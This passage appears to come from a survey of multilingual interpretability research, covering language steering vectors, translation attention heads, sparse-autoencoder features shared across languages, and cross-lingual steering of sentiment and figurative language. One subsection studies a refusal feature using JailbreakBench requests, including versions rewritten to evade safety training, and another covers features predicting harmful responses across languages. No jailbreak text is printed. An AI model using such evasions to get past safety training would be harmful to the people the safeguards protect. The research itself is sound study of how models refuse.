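Centring also has a confound when the texts are not translations. In the toy model from the first section, harmfulness adds (2, 0) and French adds (0, 3). Suppose 80% of the French texts are harmful but only 20% of the English ones are. The averages are then (1.6, 3) and (0.4, 0). After centring, a harmful French text is at (0.4, 0) and a harmful English text is at (1.6, 0), so centring has created a difference in harmfulness. The language vector becomes (1.2, 3) instead of (0, 3), and adding it to an English text would make the text more "harmful" as well as more French. Parallel sentences remove this confound because the proportion of harmful texts is the same in both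 languages.

### Corrupting the language or the meaning

Dumas and colleagues found that a model translating single words determines the output language and the concept at different layers. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for each when a model translates whole sentences. Attention heads are the components in each layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The sentences came from FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in over 200 languages, and covered translation between English and ten other languages in both directions (20 in total).

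The clean prompt contains five sentences with their translations, followed by a sixth sentence to translate. It has no instruction, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. Each corrupted prompt changes only the answers in the examples. For translation from English to French, the three prompts are:

| Prompt | Answers in the five examples | What the examples no longer indicate |
|---|---|---|
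| Clean | Correct French translations | – |
| Corrupted language | Correct translations into various other languages | That the answer should be in French |
| Corrupted meaning | Unrelated French sentences | That the answer should mean the same as the question |

These are three of the four cells of a crossed design. The missing cell, unrelated sentences in various languages, would have made it possible to measure the interaction between language and meaning.

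Lasnier and colleagues ran the model on a corrupted prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over many clean prompts, and measured how much this increased the log-probability of the correct next token:

Δ = log p(correct token, with patch) − log p(correct token, without patch)

A large Δ for the corrupted-language prompt means the head carries information about the output language. The patch is an average over different sentences, so it can't supply the answer to the current one.

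With sentences, unlike single words, the difference between two prompts may show up at any token of the answer. Lasnier and colleagues gave the model part of the correct translation and patched at the point where its predictions after the clean and corrupted prompts differed most. The choice of position mattered little in the larger models, and patching at the first token of the answer identified many of the same heads.

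Only five to ten attention heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same for all 20 translation directions. The heads that mattered for language ("language heads") were mostly different from those that mattered for meaning ("translation heads"). In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of each had a Jaccard index of 0.13, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. About 23% of each set therefore also belonged to the other, compared with about 5% for two random sets of this size.

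### Steering and ablating the heads

To check that these heads are enough to produce a translation, Lasnier and colleagues gave the model a single sentence with no examples or instructions. As it generated its answer, they added the average outputs of the top 1% of language heads and the top 1% of translation heads. Gemma 3 12B then translated about as well as it did when the prompt specified the languages. Its average score for translation out of English was 34.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. They compare this with 37.5 for a prompt with five examples, but that figure also includes translation into English, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

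Steering only one group of heads gave much worse scores on average. With translation heads alone, the model sometimes produced a good translation in Chinese or Spanish instead of French. With language heads alone, it sometimes answered just *Vrai* ("True"), but in three of the paper's five printed examples it produced a complete French translation. Presumably a bare English sentence, combined with steering towards French, already suggests translation to some extent.

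The effects of ablating heads (setting their output to zero) depended on the direction of translation. When Gemma translated out of English without the top 1% of language heads, it mixed languages, as in "les émissions de dióxido de carbono per unit of GDP". Without the translation heads, it generally stayed in French but left things out or copied the source. When it translated into English, removing the translation heads ruined the translation, but removing the language heads did much less damage and the output stayed in English. Removing the same number of random heads had much less effect in either direction. The language heads probably matter less for translation into English because a model trained mostly on English defaults to it, and they are needed mainly to override that default.

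The averages also differ in how far they generalize. The output of the top translation head was similar across translation directions, with cosines of about 0.7 to 0.9, and vectors from one direction could replace those from another with little loss. The output of the top language head was similar only between directions with the same target language or, in a few cases, with target languages that were related or written in similar scripts, such as Chinese and Japanese. Wolof vectors were consistently less similar to the others and worked less well, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the model's poor Wolof.

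### Steering a model into 32 languages

A language vector is simpler than a set of heads because it is a single difference of means at one layer. Gurgurov and colleagues compared this method with several others in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well researchers can steer a model into answering in a chosen language. The test contains 70 open-ended questions, such as "Can you explain the basics of quantum computing?", in 32 languages. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. For each target language, the model answers all 2,240 versions of the questions.

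The answers receive two scores. Forcing (F) is the share of answers in the target language according to an automatic classifier. Relevance (R) is the average rating from another language model, which judges whether an answer is coherent and on topic regardless of its language. The steering score is their harmonic mean:

S = 2FR / (F + R)

For Arabic, F was 97.1% and R was 81.8%, so their harmonic mean, S, was 88.8%. S is low if either F or R is low, but it doesn't measure whether the same answers did well on both. If half the answers were relevant but in the wrong language, and the other half were gibberish in the right one, S would be 50% even though every answer had failed. A method that does nothing still gets an F of about 3% and an S of about 6%, because one question in 32 is already in the target language.

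On Llama 3.1 8B, difference of means scored above 90% for 19 of the 32 languages. Its overall score, the harmonic mean of the average F and the average R, was 84.5%, the highest of any method. The plain average of its 32 scores is about 82%. Its lowest scores were for Tibetan (8.5%), Maltese (15.6%), Georgian (32.9%), Kazakh (42.1%) and Swahili (49.8%), which probably all make up little of the training data.

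Telling Llama which language to use scored only 67.7%. When the question was in another language and the instruction was "Respond in English", it almost always answered in the language of the question. But this weakness is specific to Llama. On Aya Expanse 8B, which was built to be multilingual, the same kind of instruction scored 90.2%, compared with 83.1% for difference of means. So these results don't show that steering generally controls language better than prompting does.

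Gurgurov and colleagues computed these language vectors by averaging activations over 10 million tokens of web text per language, and used translations only for the test questions. The vectors may therefore include differences in what people write about online in each language, like the (1.2, 3) in the toy example. The high relevance scores for most languages suggest that this did little harm to the answers, but a change in tone or emphasis would be hard to detect with a three-point rating.

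### Why probes steer erratically

Gurgurov and colleagues also trained a probe for each language to distinguish it from the others, and used the probe's weights as a steering vector. From layer 14 onwards, the probes identified the language with over 99% accuracy. Steering with their weights scored 95.7% for English, 92.3% for Chinese and 89.7% for French, but only 14.5% for Arabic, 13.5% for Ukrainian and 9.0% for Greek. The Greek score is barely better than with no steering. Steering the answer to a Spanish question with the German probe's weights produced mostly Spanish with some German mixed in: "Existen varios Methodos efectivos para lidiar con el estrés."

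On Aya, the probe for English scored only 12.2%, so the method isn't reliable even for English. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the probes overfit to quirks of the training data. Another possible reason is that a classifier can rely on any consistent difference between languages, however small, while the model's choice of words may depend on larger ones. Linear discriminant analysis fits this explanation. It starts from the difference of means but gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within a language, and it scored only 23.6% on Llama. For language at least, a direction that detects a property well can be poor for producing it.

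### Language features in sparse autoencoders

Gurgurov and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to find language vectors. They computed the difference of means between its feature activations, added it to the features, and converted the result back to a model activation. This scored 42.3% on Llama, half the score of the ordinary difference of means. Results ranged from 85.4% for Chinese to about 6% for Tibetan, Maltese, Georgian and Swahili, no better than without the intervention. The autoencoder's training data may not have covered all the languages well.

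Wong, Siddique and Sajjad (2026), in *LangFIR*, got better results by choosing only a few features. They looked for features that were active in all of 100 sentences in a language. Most of these responded to things like punctuation and spacing in any language. To filter them out, Wong and colleagues also ran the model on random token sequences and discarded every feature that was consistently active there. This usually left fewer than five features per language, and the top one was strongly active only in its own language. Random tokens replace the second language as a control, which removes the need for parallel text, but they are cruder than a translation because they have no meaning to hold fixed.

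Ablating the top two features for Portuguese or German made Llama 3.1 8B worse at predicting text in that language and had almost no effect on text in other languages. English was again the exception, as it had fewer specific features and removing them changed almost nothing. Similarly, Gemma continues to write English without its language heads. In both models, English seems to be more a default than a property the model adds, which may be why it is hard to isolate.

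To test steering, Wong and colleagues asked models to translate English sentences without naming the target language. They scored each method by multiplying the share of answers in the intended language by the BLEU score. Averaged over three models, three datasets and twelve languages, vectors built from these few features scored higher than every other method they tried, including those that use parallel text. The lead over the best alternative was at most 2.7 points. So parallel sentences are convenient for finding a language vector but not essential.

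### Language vectors and task accuracy

Unlike the experiments so far, which used language vectors to change the language of the output, Kirtane and Huang used them to improve the answers. They gave a model six worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language, and added that language's vector to the model's activations. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B solved school mathematics problems from the MGSM benchmark in 12 languages. Each vector was the average difference in activations between sets of problems in English and in the other language, with the same English solutions following both.

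To test whether the vector had to be the language's own, they replaced each language's vector with three alternatives: the vector of the nearest other language by cosine distance, the vector of the farthest, and a random vector. They rescaled each alternative to the length of the original vector.

| Vector added | Average accuracy (%) | Gain over no vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.01 | – |
| Farthest language | 62.10 | 1.09 |
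| Random | 62.43 | 1.42 |
| Nearest language | 63.59 | 2.58 |
| The language's own | 65.87 | 4.86 |

Each figure is an average over the 12 languages, with 84 test problems per language, and the random figure is also averaged over three random vectors. For each language, Kirtane and Huang used 83 other problems to choose which layer and tokens to steer and how strongly, using the same procedure for every kind of vector.

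A random vector therefore produces 1.42 points of the 4.86-point gain, or 29%. Only the remaining 3.44 points, about 35 of the 1,008 problems, can be due to the content of the language vector. The nearest language's vector beats a random one by only about 12 problems, and the farthest language's vector does worse than a random one by about three, so both differences could easily be chance. Across three repetitions with different examples, the language's own vector improved on no steering by an average of 5.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.04 to 7.77. This interval doesn't measure the uncertainty in the gain over a random vector.

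The gain also depends on tuning the settings for each language. When all languages shared one layer, strength and choice of tokens, accuracy rose only 2 points, to 63.00%. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the language's own vector raised accuracy from 61.38% to 64.31%. Random vectors raised it to 63.37%, about two thirds of that gain, although Kirtane and Huang didn't match their length to that of the language vectors here. It isn't clear why random vectors help. They may weaken the influence of the English examples, or the improvement may partly be luck.

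### Does a language vector contain only surface form?

If a language vector contained only surface form, it could still improve accuracy by making English examples look more like the question. Some results fit this explanation. Examples in the question's language gave 68.16% accuracy, so the vector provided about two thirds of that benefit. Having Llama itself translate the examples gave 66.07%, almost the same as adding the vector. Kirtane and Huang also compared where to add the vector, and adding it only to the examples worked best on average, at 64.78%.

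Adding the vector only to the question still gave 63.89%, which is better than no steering. The question was already in Swahili or Thai, so it's hard to see how pushing it further toward that language would help if the vector held only surface form. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the gain over a random vector is only about 15 problems.

The choice of sentences also affects the vector. When Kirtane and Huang computed vectors from general translated sentences, accuracy on MGSM was only 62.00%, slightly lower than with random vectors, and accuracy on XNLI fell below that of the unsteered model. Under the additive model, any representative set of translations should give the same language vector. This result suggests that language interacts with type of text, so that the differences between French and English mathematics are not the same as those between French and English news. A more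 specific confound for MGSM is that the solutions were in English in both versions, so the vector may partly represent a foreign question followed by English reasoning, which is also the format of the test.

That can't be the whole explanation. In Qwen2.5 7B, vectors computed from XNLI, which has no written reasoning, raised accuracy on MGSM from 73.64% to 77.04%, at least as much as MGSM's own vectors did. Yet vectors from MGSM had no effect, on average, on another set of arithmetic problems. How well the vectors transfer between tasks doesn't seem to depend on how similar the tasks are.

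Lasnier and colleagues found more direct evidence of content by converting the output of the top language head in Gemma 3 4B into the vocabulary tokens it promotes most. For French, these included *à* and *pour* but also "Quebec". For Portuguese, they included "Brazil", "Recife" and "soccer", and for Swahili they were largely English words such as "Tanzania", "Kenya" and "Africans". The sentences were the same in every language, so their topics can't explain this. The model seems to associate a language with the places where people speak it. Steering with such a vector could change what an answer is about as well as its language.

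The vector may also represent how well the model works in a language. Llama understands Swahili less well than English, and if this affects its activations in a consistent way, the effect is part of the average difference between the two languages. More translation pairs wouldn't remove it, because every Swahili text in the data is both in Swahili and poorly understood. Adding the Swahili vector would add this effect too, yet accuracy on Swahili problems rose from 56% to 65%, compared with 62% for random vectors, so any component for poor understanding was either small or outweighed by the benefits. A better test would be to subtract the vector from the activations on Swahili questions and see whether the model solves more of them, but Kirtane and Huang only added it.

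## Features that respond to the same meaning in several languages

A language vector combines everything that distinguishes two languages, from common words to associations with places. Sparse autoencoders allow a finer comparison because they split each activation into separate parts, called features. Researchers can then run a model on a sentence and its translation and see which features are active in both.

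### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a model's activations, usually at a single layer. An encoder first computes a strength for each of many thousands of features and sets nearly all of them to zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction v by its strength f and adds up the results:

activation = bias + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + ... + error

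Training minimizes the autoencoder's error while keeping the number of active features small. In some autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, only 10 to 20 of 16,384 features are active on a typical token. To interpret a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most, or have a language model read them and write a label.

Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning, since single numbers in an activation often have several. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mentions, for example, a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

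In the toy model from the first section, a harmful French request has the activation (2, 3). An autoencoder could describe it with a harmfulness feature along (1, 0) at strength 2 and a French feature along (0, 1) at strength 3. Translating the request into English would then switch off only the French feature. The autoencoder could instead use a single "harmful French" feature along (2, 3) at strength √13, or about 3.6. Some training methods penalize the sum of the strengths. Since 3.6 is less than 2 + 3 = 5, these methods favour the combined feature if harmful French text is common enough. The request and its translation might then have no features in common, even though the model's activations are additive. So a lack of shared features is fairly weak evidence that a model represents a meaning separately in each language.

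Another limit is the error term, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *Language Defaults Before Content* points out that changing features can't reveal anything about this part.

### The opposite of "small"

In the best-known multilingual experiment with features, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small" (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This relative of the sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the output of the parts of the model that process each token separately, instead of reconstructing activations. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others and the answer, then removed the less important features.

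The graphs suggested that the model represents the operation (finding an opposite), the word and the language with separate groups of features. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing one group at a time in the model and activating a substitute:

| Part replaced | Location of the features | Substitute | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | Features for synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
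| Word | Early layers, on the word for "small" | Features for heat, from the English word "hot" | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, last token | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in that language |

The first two swaps are the most informative, because features from an English prompt produced correct French and Chinese answers. Dumas and colleagues got a similar result by patching whole activations, which also carry information unrelated to the concept. Swapping a small group of features is likely to transfer less of this unrelated information.

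However, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their strength in the original prompt, and the swap began to work only at about four times that strength. The swap shows that these features can determine the operation in all three languages, but at normal strength the model may also depend on features outside this group.

Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs. So mostly the same features are active in each language, but the model relies on them to different degrees. The features for "large" also tended to promote the English word more directly than the French or Chinese one. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English is the default output, which fits Lasnier and colleagues' finding that Gemma hardly needs its language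 heads to write English.

The graphs also can't show how the model gets from "small" to "large". The features for opposites seem to lead to "large" by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to, but the method treats attention as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they present are successes.

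There is some evidence that the pattern isn't specific to Claude. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) used cross-layer transcoders on models trained with different mixtures of languages. It reports nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific processing in the later layers.

### Translated paragraphs and paraphrases

To see how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, then recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages, they measured the overlap between the two versions' features with the Jaccard index, as Lasnier and colleagues did for attention heads. They compared this with the overlap for unrelated paragraphs. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts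 of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

Unrelated paragraphs are a weak control here because a paragraph and its translation share names, numbers, layout and often punctuation as well as meaning. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that many of the features six languages shared most consistently just before an answer responded to a full stop or colon between the reasoning and the answer. Others responded to the verb that introduces the answer or to the start of a new step. These features are active across translations but have little to do with what the text is about.

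Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used a better set of controls. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one to the other without loss, so it is possible to change the script and nothing else. Karne took 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Serbian and Russian, added paraphrases that native speakers checked, and recorded the features active on the last token of each sentence in Gemma 3 27B. The overlaps below are Jaccard indices averaged over all the layers:

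| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script | 0.73 |
| English original and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 |

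The last token of a sentence is usually a full stop, so features for punctuation probably account for some of the 0.13. The much higher figure for the Russian paraphrase must come from something else that the two sentences share, which could be their exact meaning or their topic. Separating these would require a sentence on the same topic that makes a different statement.

The paraphrases show that roughly half of the features that seem to depend on the language would change through rewording alone. If two sets of features are equally large, an overlap of 0.63 means that 77% of each set is shared, and 0.39 means 56%. Rewording an English sentence therefore replaces about 23% of its active features, and translating the reworded sentence into Russian brings the total to about 44%.

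Karne then selected individual features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content, such as "political leaders". At layer 53, these features failed to respond to the English paraphrase in 7.3% of cases, to the Russian original in 15.4%, and to the Serbian version in 30.1%. Karne acknowledges that part of this gap arises because the features were chosen for their responses to English and Russian.

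The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem, since neither script was used in the selection. The failure rate was 25.6% for Latin script and 34.6% for Cyrillic. The two versions have the same words and meaning, so the difference must come from how the model processes the script. Karne suggests that Cyrillic Serbian is rarer in the training text. At layer 16 the rates were almost equal, so the model seems to process the two scripts similarly at first and differently later.

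### Grammar in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for shared features in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, studying concepts such as tense, number and gender in 23 languages. They used sentences from Universal Dependencies rather than translation pairs. Linguists have marked the grammar of every word in this collection.

For each concept and language, they trained a probe on the middle layer, for example to tell whether a German sentence contains a plural. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the probe's output and kept the top 32. For the same concept in different languages, these sets overlapped by up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

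To see whether the probes needed the shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every feature that was in the top set for at least two languages. In Llama 3, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%. When they removed only the most widely shared quarter of these features, it fell to 64%. The probes therefore seem to rely mostly on a small number of features.

The overlap can't come from the same names or topics appearing in every version, because the sentences differ from language to language. But a property that accompanies the grammar in every language can still be a confound. Stories tend to be in the past tense in both German and Turkish, so a feature for storytelling could appear among the top past-tense features for each language. Grammatical values can also occur together. The features for singular and masculine overlapped by 40.6%, compared with an average of 13.9% between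 different grammatical values. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words such as French *il*, which is both singular and masculine.

Probes show only what the activations contain, so Brinkmann and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the model writes. They had Llama 3 translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they fixed one feature at a multiple of its highest normal strength. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation without changing the other two. The method worked less well for some concepts, required tuning for each language and sometimes produced nonsense. Still, a single feature can make a verb plural in several languages, which is good evidence that the model uses some of these features in all of those languages.

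The autoencoders' training data may also exaggerate the overlap between languages. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs on The Pile, which is mostly English. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English represent language-specific features weakly or not at all. If so, an autoencoder with no feature for Turkish plurals would have to represent them with its features for English plurals. Aya and Llama gave similar results, but Brinkmann and colleagues trained both autoencoders on the same text, so the similarity doesn't rule out this problem.

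Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* used autoencoders trained on a balanced mixture of 61 languages to examine Tiny Aya, a model built for more than 70. At the one layer studied, about 76% of the 16,384 features were active across many languages and scripts, and only 1.4% were specific to one language. So extensive sharing doesn't require an autoencoder trained on English. But the 76% includes any broadly active feature, whether or not it responds to meaning.

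In the same project, the number of language-specific features depended heavily on the selection rule. The researchers first counted a feature as specific to a language if at least 60% of its activity came from that language. This gave 941 features, 752 of them Irish. But an average Irish token activated about 645 features, compared with 143 for English, and for that reason alone Irish dominated the activity of many features. After the researchers gave every language equal weight, only 226 language-specific features remained, 93 of them Irish.

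### Keeping only the features that survive translation

If shared features represent meaning, discarding the rest should isolate a concept. O'Reilly and colleagues, whose experiment with formal vocabularies appeared in the first section, kept only the features that were active in both an English description and its translation, then averaged their strengths. (Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations themselves.) The table gives the correlations between the similarity of two classes and the known matches:

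| Descriptions | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Long | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Three of the four combinations show a sizeable gain, but the increase from 0.18 to 0.20 is too small to mean much. Each layer had only 174 known matches and as many randomly chosen non-matches, which gives each correlation a standard error of about 0.05. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that Chinese may work better than French because it has fewer function words, but this explanation fits only the results for long descriptions.

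The features that remained have no obvious connection to the concepts. For the long description of "Author", three features were left after the comparison with Chinese. According to their automatic labels, one responds to the token "Sant", one to numerical outputs and one to the letter "N". O'Reilly and colleagues concede that such labels don't intuitively match the concept, but still regard the result as a purer representation of its meaning. The labels may be wrong, but without a recognizable feature for authors or writing, the improved correlation is the only evidence that meaning was isolated.

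That improvement could have other causes. At least some of the matching classes have the same name, such as "Author" in two vocabularies. The two English descriptions of such a pair start with the same word, as do the two French ones. Features that respond to the word itself could therefore match the classes without representing what an author is.

Deleting features may also help however they are chosen. If each description activates a few features that are noise, removing some of them makes matching classes look more alike. Deleting the same number of features at random would show how much of the gain comes from having fewer. A more demanding control would keep only the features shared by an English description and an English paraphrase. If Karne's results apply here, rewording alone would remove about half as many features as translation does. O'Reilly and colleagues ran neither control,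 so their results show that filtering features can help, but not that the benefit comes from translation.

### A refusal feature that changes sign

A feature that is active in two languages may have a different role in each. An informal experiment tested this for refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini translated malicious requests from JailbreakBench, including versions rewritten to get past a model's safety training, into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. Gemma wrote 30 tokens in response to each request, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each response was a refusal. For each feature, a logistic regression measured whether higher activation went with more refusals (a positive coefficient) or fewer (a negative one).

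Feature 14018 had a coefficient of +0.979 in English and −0.787 in Japanese. Dozens of other features predicted refusal less well in the other languages than in English, and some also changed sign. The experimenter concluded that features don't keep a stable meaning across languages.

A commenter suggested that the labels might be wrong. Japanese refusals may often begin with a polite preamble, so a response cut off at 30 tokens could end before the model refuses, and the judge would label it as an attempt to answer. A feature that consistently leads to refusal would then predict "no refusal" in Japanese, and its coefficient would change sign even though its role had not. The commenter proposed choosing a few words that mark a refusal in each language and testing whether the feature makes them more likely, which would avoid both the judge and the cut-off.

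Another problem is that the features were chosen because they were significant in English. The English p-value for feature 14018 was 0.014, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.45 for its coefficient. Suppose a feature has a true coefficient of 0.3 in every language and each estimate has this standard error. To be significant in English at the 0.05 level, its estimate has to exceed 0.74, more than twice the true value. The Japanese estimates don't have to pass this threshold, so they will average 0.3. About 84% of them will not be significant and 25% will be negative, even though the feature works the same way in both languages.

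Some features will also pass the English test by chance. Among 1,000 features unrelated to refusal, about 50 would be significant, and half of these would have the opposite sign in any given second language. The experimenter saw the same instability when starting from features that were significant in Japanese, Spanish or Dutch. Selection would produce this pattern, because results will seem strongest in whichever language is used to choose the features.

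Selection explains weaker results better than it explains a strong reversal. In Japanese, feature 14018 had a p-value of 0.999 in a test for more refusals, which corresponds to 0.001 in a test for fewer. But this was the most striking result among dozens of features and three languages. With 50 features, there would be 150 comparisons, and chance alone would produce at least one result this extreme about one time in seven. A fairer test would choose features using half of the English prompts, then compare their results on the other half with their results in Japanese.

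The autoencoder may also be poorly suited to refusal. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compared an autoencoder trained on chats with one trained on general text. The chat-trained autoencoder more faithfully reconstructed the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. A feature could therefore be unstable because of how the autoencoder divides up the activation, even if the direction itself stays the same.

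### Features for harmful responses in eight languages

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied a similar question on a much larger scale. They translated thousands of questionable requests about technology into seven languages and had three chat models respond to them. For every layer and language, they selected the five features that best predicted a harmful response and the five that best predicted a harmless one (often a refusal).

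The overlap between languages varied widely between models. In the late layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the Arabic and Russian features for harmful responses had a Jaccard index of 0.515, which corresponds to between three and four shared features out of five. In the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, no two languages had an index above 0.081 for harmful responses, which is less than one shared feature on average. English overlapped least with the other languages in the late layers of all three models, with an index of at most 0.125. So the features that predict harmful responses in English are a poor guide to those in other languages, at least near the output.

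Keeping only five features makes the comparison fairly strict, because a feature that ranks fifth in Arabic and sixth in English counts as unshared. Upadhyaya and Sikdar therefore also measured whether different features point in similar directions. In the late layers of Qwen, the average cosine between a feature and its nearest counterpart was 0.684 for Arabic and Russian but at most 0.248 for any pair that included English, so counting near-duplicates as different doesn't fully explain the isolation of English.

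The difference between languages could still come partly from the responses. If a model refuses outright in English but gives vague answers in Hindi, "harmless" describes different behaviour in the two languages, and different features should predict it. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also compare overlaps with each model's own average, not with the overlap between two random halves of the English data. Without that baseline, it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from language and how much from picking only five features.

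## Steering sentiment, figurative language and tool choice across languages

A concept direction may work in all languages even if few individual features are shared between them. The simplest check is a transfer test, in which researchers extract a direction from texts in one language (the source), steer the model with it while the model writes in another (the target), and see whether the concept appears in the output. If a direction from English reviews makes French text more favourable, it can't consist only of a preference for English words such as "great".

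### The logic of a transfer test

A direction extracted from English texts alone contains the concept effect, the English part of the interaction and any confounds, but not the language effect, because both groups of texts are in English. Applying the direction to another language tests whether it contains more than the English part of the interaction. In the toy model from the first section, harmfulness added (2, 0) in English and (1, 1) in French. The cosine between these vectors is 0.71, so the English direction would still push French text towards harm, but less efficiently than a French direction would. Successful transfer therefore shows that the two languages share part of a direction, but it doesn't rule out an interaction.

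Confounds that survive translation also transfer across languages. When the harmful examples were more often commands, the estimated direction was (2, 0, 1.5), where the third number stood for request style. Adding this direction to French activations would push them towards commands as well as harm, and a test that counted only harmful outputs would not reveal this.

When steering fails in the target language, the cause is also ambiguous. The direction may be specific to the source language, the model may be unable to produce the behaviour in the target language, or the steering strength may not suit that language.

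### Sentiment from lists of words

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) extracted sentiment directions from single words. They used a lexicon in which people had rated English words from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and took the difference of means between words above 0.8 and words below 0.2. They computed one direction from the English words alone and another from those words pooled with their machine translations into ten languages, including German, Chinese, Basque and Hausa.

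Three small models then continued 1,000 neutral sentences in each language, such as "He turned on the computer", once steered towards positive sentiment and once towards negative. A continuation counted as a success only if GPT-4.1 judged that it had the intended sentiment and a separate classifier found that it was in the prompt's language. With the English-only direction, Gemma 3 4B succeeded 95% of the time in English, 91% in German, 80% in Japanese and 55% in Hausa.

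Its success rate in Sundanese was only 26%. Much of the shortfall came from output in the wrong language, since 57% of the continuations had the right sentiment but 50% were in Sundanese. GPT-4.1 is also a less reliable judge in languages like Sundanese. A human annotator agreed with its labels of positive, negative or neutral 97% of the time for English but only 78% for Javanese.

The table shows average success rates (%) with the English-only direction, followed by those with the pooled one:

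| Languages | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Chinese, Japanese | 88.2 → 87.0 | 41.8 → 40.7 | 43.8 → 42.8 |
| Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian, Basque | 69.3 → 71.8 | 20.9 → 23.4 | 25.1 → 26.5 |
| Hausa, Javanese, Sundanese | 39.3 → 41.3 | 5.6 → 5.9 | 7.2 → 6.6 |

The pooled list helped all three models in the medium-resource languages, but in the low-resource languages it clearly helped only Gemma. The largest gain was 6 points, for Basque in Gemma, and the largest loss was 5.4 points, for Chinese in Qwen.

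Pooling may help by diluting whatever is specific to English. But the pooled list contains words from every test language, so the direction used for Basque comes partly from Basque words. Laurent and colleagues didn't test any language outside the list. Dumas and colleagues' average over languages had a similar flaw.

Laurent and colleagues also applied the two directions at different strengths, choosing from 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They used 0.5 for the English-only direction and 0.75 or 1 for the pooled one. Since 0.5 was the lowest option, the English-only direction might have done better at an even lower strength. For Hausa in Gemma, they rescaled the English-only direction to the length of the pooled one and applied it at the same strength, to the same parts of the activations. This raised its success rate from 54.6% to 56.5%, compared with 58.9% for the pooled direction. So nearly half of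 the pooled direction's 4.3-point advantage came from strength and placement. The remaining 2.4 points were not statistically significant, although the difference in sentiment alone was significant.

Translation also leaves some confounds in place. Laurent and colleagues kept the English ratings for the translated words, so a word counts as positive in Javanese because its English counterpart does. In every language, the negative list presumably contains more words about illness and violence than the positive one, so steering could change the sentiment of a text partly by changing its subject.

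### Figurative language in six languages

Figures of speech are a harder test because idioms in particular depend on the wording of one language. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. For each figure and language, they took the difference between the mean activations for figurative examples and for literal image captions. They then asked four models to continue other captions, using prompts that didn't mention style.

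Their measure, the Target Behavior Rate, is the percentage of continuations in which another language model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, detects the intended figure of speech. A human annotator agreed with 93.5% of its labels on 800 English and Chinese outputs.

Six languages give 30 combinations of source and target for each of idiom, metaphor and irony. Sarcasm has only 12, because Liu and colleagues found suitable data in only four languages. With four models, this makes 408 comparisons, nearly all with 500 prompts each. On average, steering raised the rate from 12.1% to 20.4%. It produced a statistically significant increase in 233 comparisons and a significant decrease in six.

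| Figure of speech | Without steering (%) | With a direction from another language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2 | 49.4 |
| Idiom | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Irony | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Sarcasm | 1.3 | 2.3 |

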